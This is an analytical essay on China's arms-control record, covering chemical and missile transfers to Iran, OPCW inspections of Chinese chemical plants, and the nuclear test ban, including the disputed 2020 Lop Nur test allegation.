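The ships carrying the sodium perchlorate were still in port when newspapers named them, so Beijing had a chance to stop the cargo. It reached Iran between mid-February and late March, according to shipping data in Ynet's *Powering Iran's war machine*. The cargo had also been inspected at a dangerous-goods warehouse in Taicang, according to shipping sources in The Diplomat's *What Is Iran Doing With 1000 Tons of Sodium Perchlorate From China* (2025), so somebody at the port must have known what it was. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned five Chinese companies over missile propellant ingredients.

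The trade appears to have continued after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *China Fuelling Iran's Ballistic Missiles* (Yan, 2026) reported that four Iranian ships had since reached Iran from the port of Gaolan in Zhuhai, probably with more sodium perchlorate. The evidence is circumstantial. The ships belonged to Iran's state shipping line, Gaolan has some of China's largest chemical storage terminals, and Western intelligence sources pointed to the same cargo. Nobody has published an inspection of the cargo.

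Iranian customs records show about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use drone and missile parts, including electronics, from China to Iran's Defense Ministry in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*. These records are stronger evidence than an anonymous official's word because they come from the recipient. Beijing denies fueling the war and says it strictly controls dual-use exports. It does not recognize unilateral American sanctions on trade with Iran.

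### Policy, weak enforcement or tolerated trade

American officials disagreed about how much Beijing knew of the transfers after 2000. George Tenet, the CIA director, told senators in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own but that the government condoned some of their activities. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, said in 2026 that Beijing seemed "quite nervous" about such cooperation, and that the transfers might be illicit or lack its approval (Defense Priorities, *China's missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says*, 2026).

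Weak enforcement could plausibly explain transfers of small items. In 2009 a Shanghai company ordered 108 pressure gauges, which can be used in centrifuges, from a Swiss manufacturer through an agent in Taiwan, for delivery to Iran. Customs officers in any country could miss an order that small, but they would find it harder to miss a thousand tons of a hazardous chemical bound for Iran on ships that newspapers have named.

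Beijing can also act against proliferation when it wants to. In 2004 John Bolton, an American official who rarely praised China, thanked it for helping to block chemicals that North Korea could have used in its nuclear weapons program. In 2002 Chinese officials reportedly told Pakistan that they knew Khan was bribing people in China and that they wanted him out.

Companies that stood to lose American business responded to pressure. From 2006, NORINCO, Great Wall and other sanctioned state firms sought American training and set up internal compliance programs, and Washington lifted its sanctions on Great Wall in 2008. But in 2011 NORINCO and two other state companies tried to sell Muammar Gaddafi $200 million of arms despite a UN embargo. A trader like Lee, whose business was with Iran, had little reason to fear losing access to the United States, and only the Chinese police could have stopped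 him.

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had never put much effort into stopping such sales and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". The missile-related exports since about 2004 seem best described as tolerated trade. Beijing may not have ordered them, but it knew enough to stop many of them and decided it was not worth it. In the early 1980s, by contrast, the sales were government policy.

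Finished weapons would be harder than parts to explain as private trade. In July 2026, three sources told Reuters that Iran would soon receive the first of up to 400 Chinese shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile launchers in a deal worth $60 million to $70 million, according to AsiaOne's *Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say* (2026). In September, the US Treasury sanctioned a representative of Iran's Defense Ministry in Beijing, who it said was buying complete weapons systems as well as parts, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). In November, Washington imposed sanctions over efforts to supply Iran with portable air-defense weapons, according to The National's *US issues sanctions over efforts to supply Iran with portable air-defence weapons* (2026).

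These missiles are far too small to fall under China's promises about ballistic missiles. But China's arms export regulations put weapons sales under the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If the launchers reached Iran from China, either those bodies approved the sale or someone exported hundreds of weapons without their approval.

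## Chemical weapons inspections in China

Unlike its trade in missile parts and rocket fuel, China's chemical industry is subject to international inspections. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, have visited Chinese factories since the late 1990s under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's page on the country, *la República Popular China*, China signed the convention on 13 January 1993 and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect.

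All 193 members of the convention accept the same ban and the same inspections, whereas the NPT privileges its five nuclear-weapon states. The *People's Daily*'s old complaint about unequal treaties therefore doesn't apply to the convention.

### Four kinds of plant

Many ingredients of poison gas also go into plastics, pesticides and ink, so the negotiators could not simply ban them. They sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous each one is and how much industry needs it. They also added a fourth group of plants that make nothing on the lists. The OPCW (2025) gives these worldwide figures for 2024:

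| Kind of plant | Typical chemicals | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas and other agents with almost no peaceful use | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes and also to make mustard gas | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a gas weapon of the First World War, now used to make plastics | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Drugs, pesticides and other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 |

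The fourth group, by far the largest, is included because making chemical weapons takes equipment as well as ingredients. A factory that makes phosphorus-based pesticides has some of the reactors and skills needed to make a nerve agent.

Every year each government collects figures from its companies and declares them to the OPCW. For plants with listed chemicals, it also declares what they expect to make the following year. In 2023 China declared 1,450 plants, of which 1,390 were large enough to inspect, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Those 1,390 were about 28 percent of the world's inspectable plants. The ministry says that China has always declared on time. If so, it does better than many members. Of the 102 that declared their 2023 activities, 76 met the deadline.

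The OPCW, not the host government, chooses which plants to inspect. It returns to Schedule 2 plants according to the risk it assigns them. It picks Schedule 3 and other plants at random, with weights that spread the inspections among countries. The convention caps the number of these random inspections a country can receive each year at 20 or at three plus 5 percent of its declared plants, whichever is lower. The cap reaches 20 at 340 plants, and China has about four times as many.

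### One inspection, from notice to report

In the last week of November 2026 a team visited three factories in eastern China, including Zhejiang Guobang Pharmaceutical in Shaoxing. All three belonged to the fourth group. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced within days, in *浙江安徽三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026), that they had passed. The notice doesn't describe the visits, but the convention's Verification Annex sets out the procedure for such plants in some detail.

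The OPCW must notify the government at least 120 hours before the team reaches the plant. (For a Schedule 2 plant, 48 hours is enough.) The inspectors enter the country at an agreed point, where officials may check their equipment, and travel to the plant with an escort. Managers there have up to three hours to brief them on the layout, production lines and safety rules. The inspection can then last no more than 24 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.

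The inspectors check whether the factory is doing what the government declared and, more importantly, whether anyone there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They tour the declared production lines and look at reactors, pipework, storage and waste treatment. They have a right to see company records at a Schedule 2 plant, but at a plant in the fourth group they see them only if both sides agree that it would help.

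Inspectors can also ask for samples. Plant staff normally draw the sample while the inspectors watch, and the host may keep a duplicate. The team analyzes the sample on site if it can, and otherwise it goes to laboratories approved by the OPCW. *China Chemical Overview*, published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on weapons threats, lists two of these laboratories in China. Sampling is rare. Inspectors used it in 6 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, and in none in 2021 or 2022.

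A drug company would worry that an inspection might reveal its recipe to a rival. The convention deals with this through managed access, rules that let the host limit what inspectors see without preventing them from doing their job. Staff may remove sensitive papers from an office, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. They may insist that the analysis of a sample show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If the host blocks access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

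After the inspection, the team leader gives the host written preliminary findings, and both sides review them within 24 hours. The inspectors then have ten days to write their final report. The host can attach comments before the report goes to the head of the OPCW.

The report is confidential, so the public knows only what the Chinese ministry chose to announce about the Shaoxing inspection. The ministry said that the declaration matched the company's activities and that the company had done nothing the convention bans. Two weeks earlier, the ministry's *上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026) had announced the same result in the same words for three other plants, including a Shanghai factory that carries the name of Japan's Mitsubishi Gas Chemical.

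Almost any country can expect a clean result. In 2024 the inspectors recorded no unresolved uncertainty about compliance at any of the 200 plants they visited. They found issues that needed further attention in 11 inspections, and in 108 they recommended that governments add information to their declarations. Most of these problems are about paperwork. The inspections are good at catching sloppy declarations, and they make it risky to run a weapons line inside a large commercial factory. Like all routine inspections, they don't cover undeclared sites.

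### How far the Chinese count holds up

According to China's State Council Information Office, China had received 701 chemical weapons inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants.

The OPCW does not usually publish totals by country, but the Chinese figures pass two rough checks. First, they grow at a plausible pace. The industry ministry had counted 570 inspections by 28 November 2026, 28 of them in 2026, which implies 542 by the end of 2025 and 34 during that year. Second, they are well below the worldwide total. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018) counts 3,562 industry inspections since 1997, and the annual figures for the next seven years add another 1,200. China's 508 by the end of 2024 would be about 11 percent of them.

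In April 2023 the Foreign Ministry counted 621 inspections, 475 of industry and 146 at sites with Japan's abandoned chemical weapons. The 475 probably isn't comparable with the later 508. If it were, only 33 of the next 80 inspections would have been at industrial plants and the other 47 at abandoned-weapons sites, but the OPCW carried out just 13 inspections at those sites in 2024. The most likely explanation is that the 475 includes visits to the small laboratory that the convention allows China to run for Schedule 1 chemicals. That laboratory belongs to a military institute, so a count of civilian plants would leave it out.

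China's claim to have received the most inspections of any country is probably true, because Beijing would be embarrassed if the OPCW's records contradicted it. But China has 28 percent of the inspectable plants and has received only 11 percent of the inspections. Its share of inspections was about 9 percent from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic.

The cap on random inspections explains much of the gap. China's proportional share of the 147 inspections of Schedule 3 and other plants in 2024 would have been about 41, about twice the 20 that the convention permits. In 2016 China received the maximum, with 7 inspections at Schedule 3 plants and 13 at plants in the fourth group. The cap applies to every country, so it doesn't show that China was avoiding inspectors, but it does mean that a typical Chinese plant is rarely inspected. At the 2025 pace, inspectors would need about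 40 years to visit every inspectable plant in China once, compared with about 25 years for the world as a whole at the 2024 pace.

### What China wants to change

China (2023) submitted a position paper on industry inspections for a conference that reviews how the convention is working. Much like a trade association, China complains about how often foreign inspectors visit its factories, how much work they cause and how much discretion they have in judging what they find, but it doesn't question whether they should be let in.

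Some of the requests are technical and would probably help everyone. Companies often misreport which chemicals they make because the categories are confusing, so China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals, cross-checked it with the OPCW and published it in 2019. China wants the OPCW to build a similar database and to set common rules for reporting imports and exports, because the importing and exporting countries' figures frequently disagree. In 2024 the OPCW still found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 largest transfers.

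Other requests would reduce inspections in China in particular. Plants that handle flame retardants and similar products now make up 60 to 70 percent of the world's declared Schedule 2 plants, and China wants inspectors to visit them less often because the chemicals have become ordinary commercial goods. It also wants to change the random draw for plants in the fourth group, in which inspectors give priority to plants they have never visited. China cites an OPCW estimate that within five to eight years only 30 countries, down from 50, will have any unvisited plants left. The draw would then concentrate on countries with long lists of plants, and China's list is the longest. China proposes counting a plant as unvisited again once enough years have passed since its first inspection, which would bring smaller countries back into the draw.

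In 2024, other OPCW members were also discussing several of the problems China sees, including how well the draw works. None of China's 2023 proposals would make inspections more intrusive. Still, its bargaining over how often they happen suggests that it expects them to continue.

During the pandemic, China made some practical concessions, setting up five temporary points of entry and letting inspection teams in during public holidays. But inspections worldwide fell from 241 in 2019 to 80 in 2021, and China received only 15 in 2022.

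### Japan's abandoned weapons

Most inspections outside industry concern Japan's conduct more than China's. Japanese troops used chemical weapons in China during the war, and in 1945 they buried or dumped the rest. China has found these weapons at more than 120 locations in 18 provinces and other regions. According to the State Council Information Office, the weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war ended.

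By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, China gained the right to have Japan destroy the chemical weapons it had abandoned on Chinese territory. The convention requires each party to destroy the weapons it abandoned on another party's territory, so Japan would have had no such duty towards China if China had stayed out. Japan must supply technology and experts as well as money. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023) quotes the duty to destroy the weapons at its start.

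When China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, it attached a declaration urging states that had abandoned chemical weapons abroad to meet their obligation to destroy them. The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, which gave countries with large chemical industries a good reason to join. China may also have waited for the United States. Its legislature approved ratification in 1996, but China did not formally ratify until April 1997, on the same day as the United States.

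Besides accepting inspections, China had to destroy its former chemical weapons production facilities or convert them to peaceful use under OPCW supervision when it joined the convention. It was one of 14 states that together declared 97 such facilities. By the end of 2023, the head of the OPCW had certified that all 97 had been destroyed or converted. China declared no chemical weapons stockpile of its own.

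The cleanup has been slow. Japan has missed four deadlines, and the current plan ends in 2027. By the end of March 2023, it had destroyed about 66,000 of the recovered weapons. According to the OPCW, it had destroyed 118,620 of roughly 153,700 declared weapons by the end of 2024, and the pace that year was the fastest ever. China is not satisfied, and its delegation said at the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026 that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 percent, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

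China wants the work that inspectors do at these sites, and it also uses the sites for diplomacy. The head of the OPCW and envoys from 12 countries toured them from 31 August to 5 September 2026, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman pointed out that the trip coincided with the anniversary of Japan's defeat (Shao and Wan, 2026, *外交部介绍禁止化学武器组织代表团访华情况*). The 193 inspections outside civilian industry, more than a quarter of China's total, are therefore poor evidence that China will accept inspections it doesn't want. The 508 at commercial plants are much better evidence.

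### The *Yinhe*

Neither group of inspections began with an accusation. The closest China has come to an inspection that did was in 1993, before the convention was in force. That summer, American intelligence concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both can be used to make chemical weapons, and the convention lists thiodiglycol on Schedule 2 and thionyl chloride on Schedule 3.

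China investigated and told Washington that the chemicals were not on board. The United States did not believe it, and under American pressure, Gulf ports turned the ship away, leaving it at sea for weeks. Beijing then agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi officials opened the containers with American experts present. They found neither chemical, and on 4 September representatives of the three governments signed a statement confirming this. The United States refused to apologize, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

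The bitterness that Kan describes in China after the *Yinhe* affair is understandable, because China had told the truth and its accuser faced no consequences for being wrong. But China was already wary of inspections based on accusations. When it signed the convention, six months before the ship sailed, it warned states not to abuse challenge inspections to the detriment of security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. The affair gave Beijing a vivid example of what it had been worried about. China still ratified the convention, with the challenge provisions intact.

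China has since opposed other procedures that start from an allegation. In June 2018 it was one of 24 states that voted against giving the OPCW a role in identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It then voted against the organisation's budget for five years running because the budget funded that work. China argues that the convention does not provide for a team to identify those responsible and that investigations should follow the convention's existing procedures, which include the challenge inspection.

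### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW gives the host as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Its Executive Council of 41 member states can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. After the team arrives, the host has up to 108 hours to let it inside the perimeter, where it can work for up to 84 hours. Managed access also applies, so the host can shield military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

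No government has made such a request of China or any other country in almost three decades. Governments rarely explain why they didn't do something, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but several are fairly clear.

A country that requests a challenge inspection has to back its request with evidence, which may reveal how its spies obtained it. It also has to expect the inspectors to find something. A government with a small illicit laboratory would have more than four days to clean it out while negotiating the inspectors' access. If they then found nothing, the suspect could cite the result as proof of innocence, and the accuser would be embarrassed, as the United States was over the *Yinhe*. The target could also request an inspection in return. That would be awkward for the United States, because a 1998 American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security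 grounds.

Governments that suspect a violation have easier options than a challenge inspection. They can raise the matter privately, ask for clarification through the OPCW, impose sanctions or go public. When Syria's chemical weapons became a crisis, the OPCW set up a special fact-finding mission and never used the challenge procedure.

The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, and the possibility of one may deter some cheating. But the longer members go without using the procedure, the more hostile the first request will look. China has accepted a legal duty to admit inspectors to any site at short notice, but because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, nobody knows whether China would comply.

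### American doubts and China's reply

A challenge inspection could in principle test US suspicions about China's work on pharmaceutical-based agents. These are drugs, such as derivatives of the painkiller fentanyl, that can knock people out or kill them when sprayed as an aerosol. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas of this kind into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. The convention permits toxic chemicals for medicine, defensive research and some law enforcement, so a laboratory working on such drugs could be doing legitimate research or developing a weapon, and the two look much alike from outside.

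The United States "cannot certify that China has met its obligations" because of Chinese research on these agents and on toxins with possible military uses, according to a US Defense Department report quoted by The Statesman. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, raised the same concern at an OPCW conference, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper also reports that the US Commerce Department sanctioned the Chinese military's Academy of Military Medical Sciences in 2021. The academy houses one of the laboratories that the OPCW has approved to analyze inspectors' samples, a designation the laboratory received in 2007.

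The American statement that it "cannot certify" China's compliance is weaker than a finding that China has broken the convention. The United States has not publicly identified a Chinese weapon, stockpile or production site. It is worried about the intentions behind Chinese research, and such suspicions are hard to prove and, after the *Yinhe*, easy for Beijing to dismiss.

China has replied in general terms that it opposes the research, development and use of chemical weapons by anyone under any circumstances, and that every inspection so far has confirmed its compliance. The second claim may well be true, but it doesn't address the American concern. Routine inspectors in Shaoxing check whether a drug factory matches its declaration, and they don't visit military medical institutes to ask what the research is for.

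## The nuclear test ban: signed, monitored, not ratified

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would also let its members send inspectors where they suspect a violation, but the treaty isn't in force yet, partly because China hasn't ratified it. China was among the first countries to sign, in September 1996, but thirty years later it still hasn't ratified. It says it has stopped testing, and it hosts stations that monitor for explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused it of having tested anyway.

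### Every nuclear explosion, however small

The CTBT forbids all nuclear explosions, whether for weapons or peaceful purposes, including underground ones, which the 1963 test ban left legal. The text doesn't define a nuclear explosion. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the negotiators all understood it to mean one that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. This understanding is called the zero-yield standard. A laboratory may still crush plutonium with chemical explosives, as long as any chain reaction dies out. If the reaction grows, the experiment breaks the rule even if it releases very little energy.

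The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. Nine have not, according to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organization preparing to enforce the ban. They include China and the United States, which signed but never ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In total, 188 countries have signed and about 180 have ratified.

Beijing says it supports the treaty's early entry into force. The usual explanation for its delay is that it is waiting for Washington. This fits its record on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified on the same day as the United States. In 2013 Lassina Zerbo, then the new head of the CTBTO, said he would encourage China to "take the lead" among the holdouts, according to The Astana Times' *New Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Chief Visits China*. China still has not ratified. Its ratification would remove an excuse for the other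 eight holdouts, though the treaty could not enter into force until they ratified too.

### Forty-five tests and a fight over inspections

China conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996. About half were in the atmosphere, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The 2025 white paper by China's State Council Information Office presents this total as the smallest of any nuclear-weapon state and as proof of restraint, although by most counts Britain also conducted 45.

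China kept testing while it negotiated the ban. Formal talks began in Geneva in January 1994, and *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (1994) describes two Chinese tests that seismologists in Norway recorded that year. China stopped testing in 1996 and declared a moratorium.

In Geneva, China asked for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those engineers once hoped to use to dig canals. It dropped this demand in June 1996, when the other governments agreed that members could reconsider the question ten years after the treaty took effect. It held out longer over what could trigger an on-site inspection. The United States wanted to be able to request inspections based on its own intelligence. China objected that this would favor the country with the most satellites and spies, and would give that country a pretext for inspecting military sites unrelated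 to testing.

The result was a compromise. Members may cite data from satellites and other technical means if they collected it consistently with international law, which leaves little room for evidence from spies. The negotiators also made inspections harder to approve by requiring 30 votes on the treaty's 51-member Executive Council instead of a simple majority, so 22 members can block an inspection by opposing it or abstaining. Challenge inspections for chemical weapons, by contrast, go ahead unless the Chemical Weapons Convention's own council votes to stop them. When China signed the test ban, it added a statement opposing the abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage, to infringe its sovereignty.

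So China accepted that inspectors might one day come to its test site uninvited, but only after making it difficult to send them. Unlike the treaties on Antarctica and the seabed, the ban also required China to give up something it had reason to want. Countries use test explosions to learn whether new warhead designs work, and China had far less test data than either superpower. SWP (2026), a German foreign policy institute, judges that renewed testing would benefit China and Russia more than the United States. Because China had more to gain from testing, its signature is better evidence of restraint than most of its other treaties, but it also has a stronger motive to cheat.

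### The listening posts

The CTBTO checks for explosions with the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. It uses four kinds of sensor:

- Seismic stations (170) record waves that travel through the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations (11) listen for sound in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations (60) pick up very low-frequency sound in the air.
- Radionuclide stations (80) collect radioactive particles and gases, with the laboratories to help identify them.

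Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound sensors can show that something exploded. Only radioactive debris can prove that the explosion was nuclear, and a well-sealed underground test may release none.

Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. A computer compares the average shaking over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. It then looks for signals at several stations that could have come from one place at one time, and analysts review the result. Some stations use arrays of sensors to pick up weak signals. According to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), an array improves sensitivity by at most the square root of the number of sensors, so sixteen sensors can detect a signal up to four times weaker than one sensor can.

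China agreed to host eleven stations and one laboratory. CTBTO (2017) gives the dates of the first certifications, which confirm that a station meets the network's technical standards:

| Place | Type of station | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou | Radionuclide | December 2016 |
| Guangzhou | Radionuclide | September 2017 |
| Hailar | Primary seismic, nine sensors | November 2017 |
| Lanzhou | Primary seismic, nine sensors | November 2017 |
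| Beijing | Radionuclide | December 2017 |
| Kunming | Infrasound | August 2025 |
| Xi'an and Shanghai | Auxiliary seismic | Process began in October 2025 |

The remaining stations are an infrasound station in Beijing and auxiliary seismic stations in Beijing and Kunming. The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper did not include them among the certified stations.

Zerbo visited a station under construction in Kunming in August 2013, but China's first station was not certified until 2016, twenty years after the country signed the treaty. Four more were certified within a year, and then none for almost eight years. By the middle of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 292 of the 321 stations worldwide, or 91 percent (CTBTO, 2025). By the end of that summer, 6 of China's 11 were certified. The delay is a little less serious than these figures suggest, because uncertified stations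 can also send data. When the radionuclide station in Lanzhou became the first to be certified, five others in China were already transmitting regularly, according to CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016).

Hosting a station reveals little about China's weapons. Chinese institutions, such as Beijing's disease control center and Guangdong's radiation monitoring agency, run the stations. Data from Hailar and Lanzhou pass through a national center in Beijing on their way to Vienna. Foreigners don't need to go near the test site at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang. Hosting stations therefore counts as data exchange on the ladder from declaration to challenge inspection.

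The data are still useful. The CTBTO said that the stations at Hailar and Lanzhou filled an important gap in its coverage of the region, and with them operating, a large explosion at Lop Nur would be very hard to hide. But China could stop sending data, since the treaty doesn't yet oblige it to supply any. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, the US State Department reported in 2020 that China had blocked access to data from its seismic sensors. If China cut off its data, stations in neighboring countries would still collect theirs. One of them, in Kazakhstan, recorded the signal behind the American accusation of testing.

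### 9:18 on 22 June 2020

The United States had hinted at Chinese testing for years. In 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not call this a violation. Its 2020 report cited excavation at Lop Nur, the use of explosive containment chambers and possible preparations to run the site year-round, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

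On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. He said that China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, or setting it off in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reached the surrounding rock. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary, gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the seismic magnitude as about 2.75.

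The figure of 10 tons that press reports attach to the event also came from Yeaw. According to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, he calculated it for a blast "fully coupled in hard rock", with no cavity at all. If China did use a cavity, as DiNanno alleged, the explosion was larger. Liang and Kitov report how much various cavities muffle a blast, and multiplying by 10 tons gives the possible sizes:

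| Setting | Muffling factor | Implied explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Packed into hard rock | 1 | 10 tons |
| Long cavity like a tunnel | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons |
| Salt dome, the best result on record | 70 | 700 tons |

China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, not salt. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-ton explosion takes a cavity about 20 meters in radius. An explosion of 200 to 400 tons would match DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". The volume needed is proportional to the explosion's size, so hiding 300 tons would take a radius of about 13 meters, or some 10,000 cubic meters of excavated rock. Kitov also warns that gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

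The size determines what China could have learned. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that explosions under 100 tons are useful for safety tests and for simple low-yield weapons. Explosions between 100 and 1,000 tons let a country start to improve its designs for compact warheads.

Seismologists can usually tell a large explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site and found that its waves looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past tests.

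The 2020 event was much harder to judge. China's tests of the 1990s had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake education group, so even the weakest shook the ground more than a hundred times as strongly as the 2020 event did. A signal that faint may reach only one good station, and background noise hides parts of it. Small earthquakes and mine blasts of that size are very common. By Yeaw's own estimate, 5 tons of conventional explosive would have produced the same signal as a 10-ton nuclear blast.

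On 6 February, CTBTO head Robert Floyd responded to reports of a test in the hundreds of tons by saying that the organization's monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion (CTBTO, 2026). After Yeaw published the time of the alleged test, Floyd said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tons at which it can identify a nuclear test, and he said the data alone could not establish their cause. This was a weaker claim than he had made in October 2025, when he said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere" (CTBTO, 2025).

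Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometers apart. A single explosion wouldn't explain that, although locations based on such weak signals can be badly wrong. Steven Gibbons, one of the seismologists who studied the 2022 earthquake, also noticed an extra signal from a similar direction, about ten seconds before the one American officials had highlighted. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reproduced Gibbons's posts, which reached no conclusion.

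NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation that had recorded China's tests in 1994, found compressional waves that were strong relative to shear waves, as an explosion would produce. But it said earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was also inconclusive.

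Kitov used a more sensitive method, which searches the records for signals resembling those of known events nearby. The network's official bulletin lists only one event in the region between 21 and 23 June, a shock that came an hour after the alleged test and was too strong to have been it. Kitov's search found 30, and their timing suggested that most came from mines and other industry. No analyst has reviewed this computer-generated list, but it gives an idea of how many small events around Lop Nur go unrecorded in an ordinary week.

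Beijing called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, which gave the suspicion some basis. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, relied on the CTBTO's first statement, according to China's Foreign Ministry. After Floyd's second statement, which was less helpful to China, a ministry spokeswoman repeated the denial (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026)).

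The published evidence fits a small Chinese nuclear test about as well as it fits a mine blast or a minor earthquake. The United States may have better evidence that it hasn't released. US accusations of this kind have a mixed record, as the *Yinhe* showed, and so do Chinese denials, since officials also denied the uranium transfer to Pakistan. Given the public evidence, the accusation should lower confidence in China's moratorium somewhat, but it doesn't settle whether China broke it.

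### Visits, sensors and an "unverifiable" treaty

On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss how to monitor tests better, including how to detect explosions "of any yield". They presented this as a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misjudgment without limiting weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), the head of the US nuclear weapons agency had suggested something similar in 2023. Officials from the five countries met in New York in the week of 5 October, but no government has said publicly what they discussed.

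During that week CNN reported that Washington and Beijing had been talking about visiting each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). The informal, fairly low-level discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the two sides also raised the possibility of visiting test sites. CNN's sources said the idea came from China, and the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性*, repeated this without objection. On 9 October, however, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that China had not proposed the visits.

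The denial was about who proposed the visits, and the talks may still have taken place. Beijing might not want to appear to have asked for them, or later accounts may have exaggerated a casual remark. China shows foreigners some nuclear sites when it can choose them. In March 2026 it took ambassadors from nearly 20 countries around the "816" plant in Chongqing, which has been out of use for decades. A visit to Lop Nur would be a much bigger concession, and there is no public sign that Beijing has agreed to one.

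The day before the Chinese denial, Yeaw repeated the American accusation at a UN side event that several diplomats described as "confrontational". In its announcement, the US mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw argued more narrowly that the treaty's verification system cannot check compliance with the zero-yield standard.

Yeaw is right on that narrow point, because no network of distant sensors can rule out an explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT. But a weapons designer would learn little from such an explosion, and more informative tests are easier to detect. The treaty's critics and defenders mostly disagree about tests in between, from a few tons to a few hundred tons, especially if the tester digs a cavity to muffle the explosion.

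Monitoring in that range could improve a good deal at known test sites. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whom Liang cites, estimated in 2020 that comparison with records of past tests might reveal new ones there down to yields of a few tons or less. Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect*, reports that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to get better at recognizing decoupled blasts.

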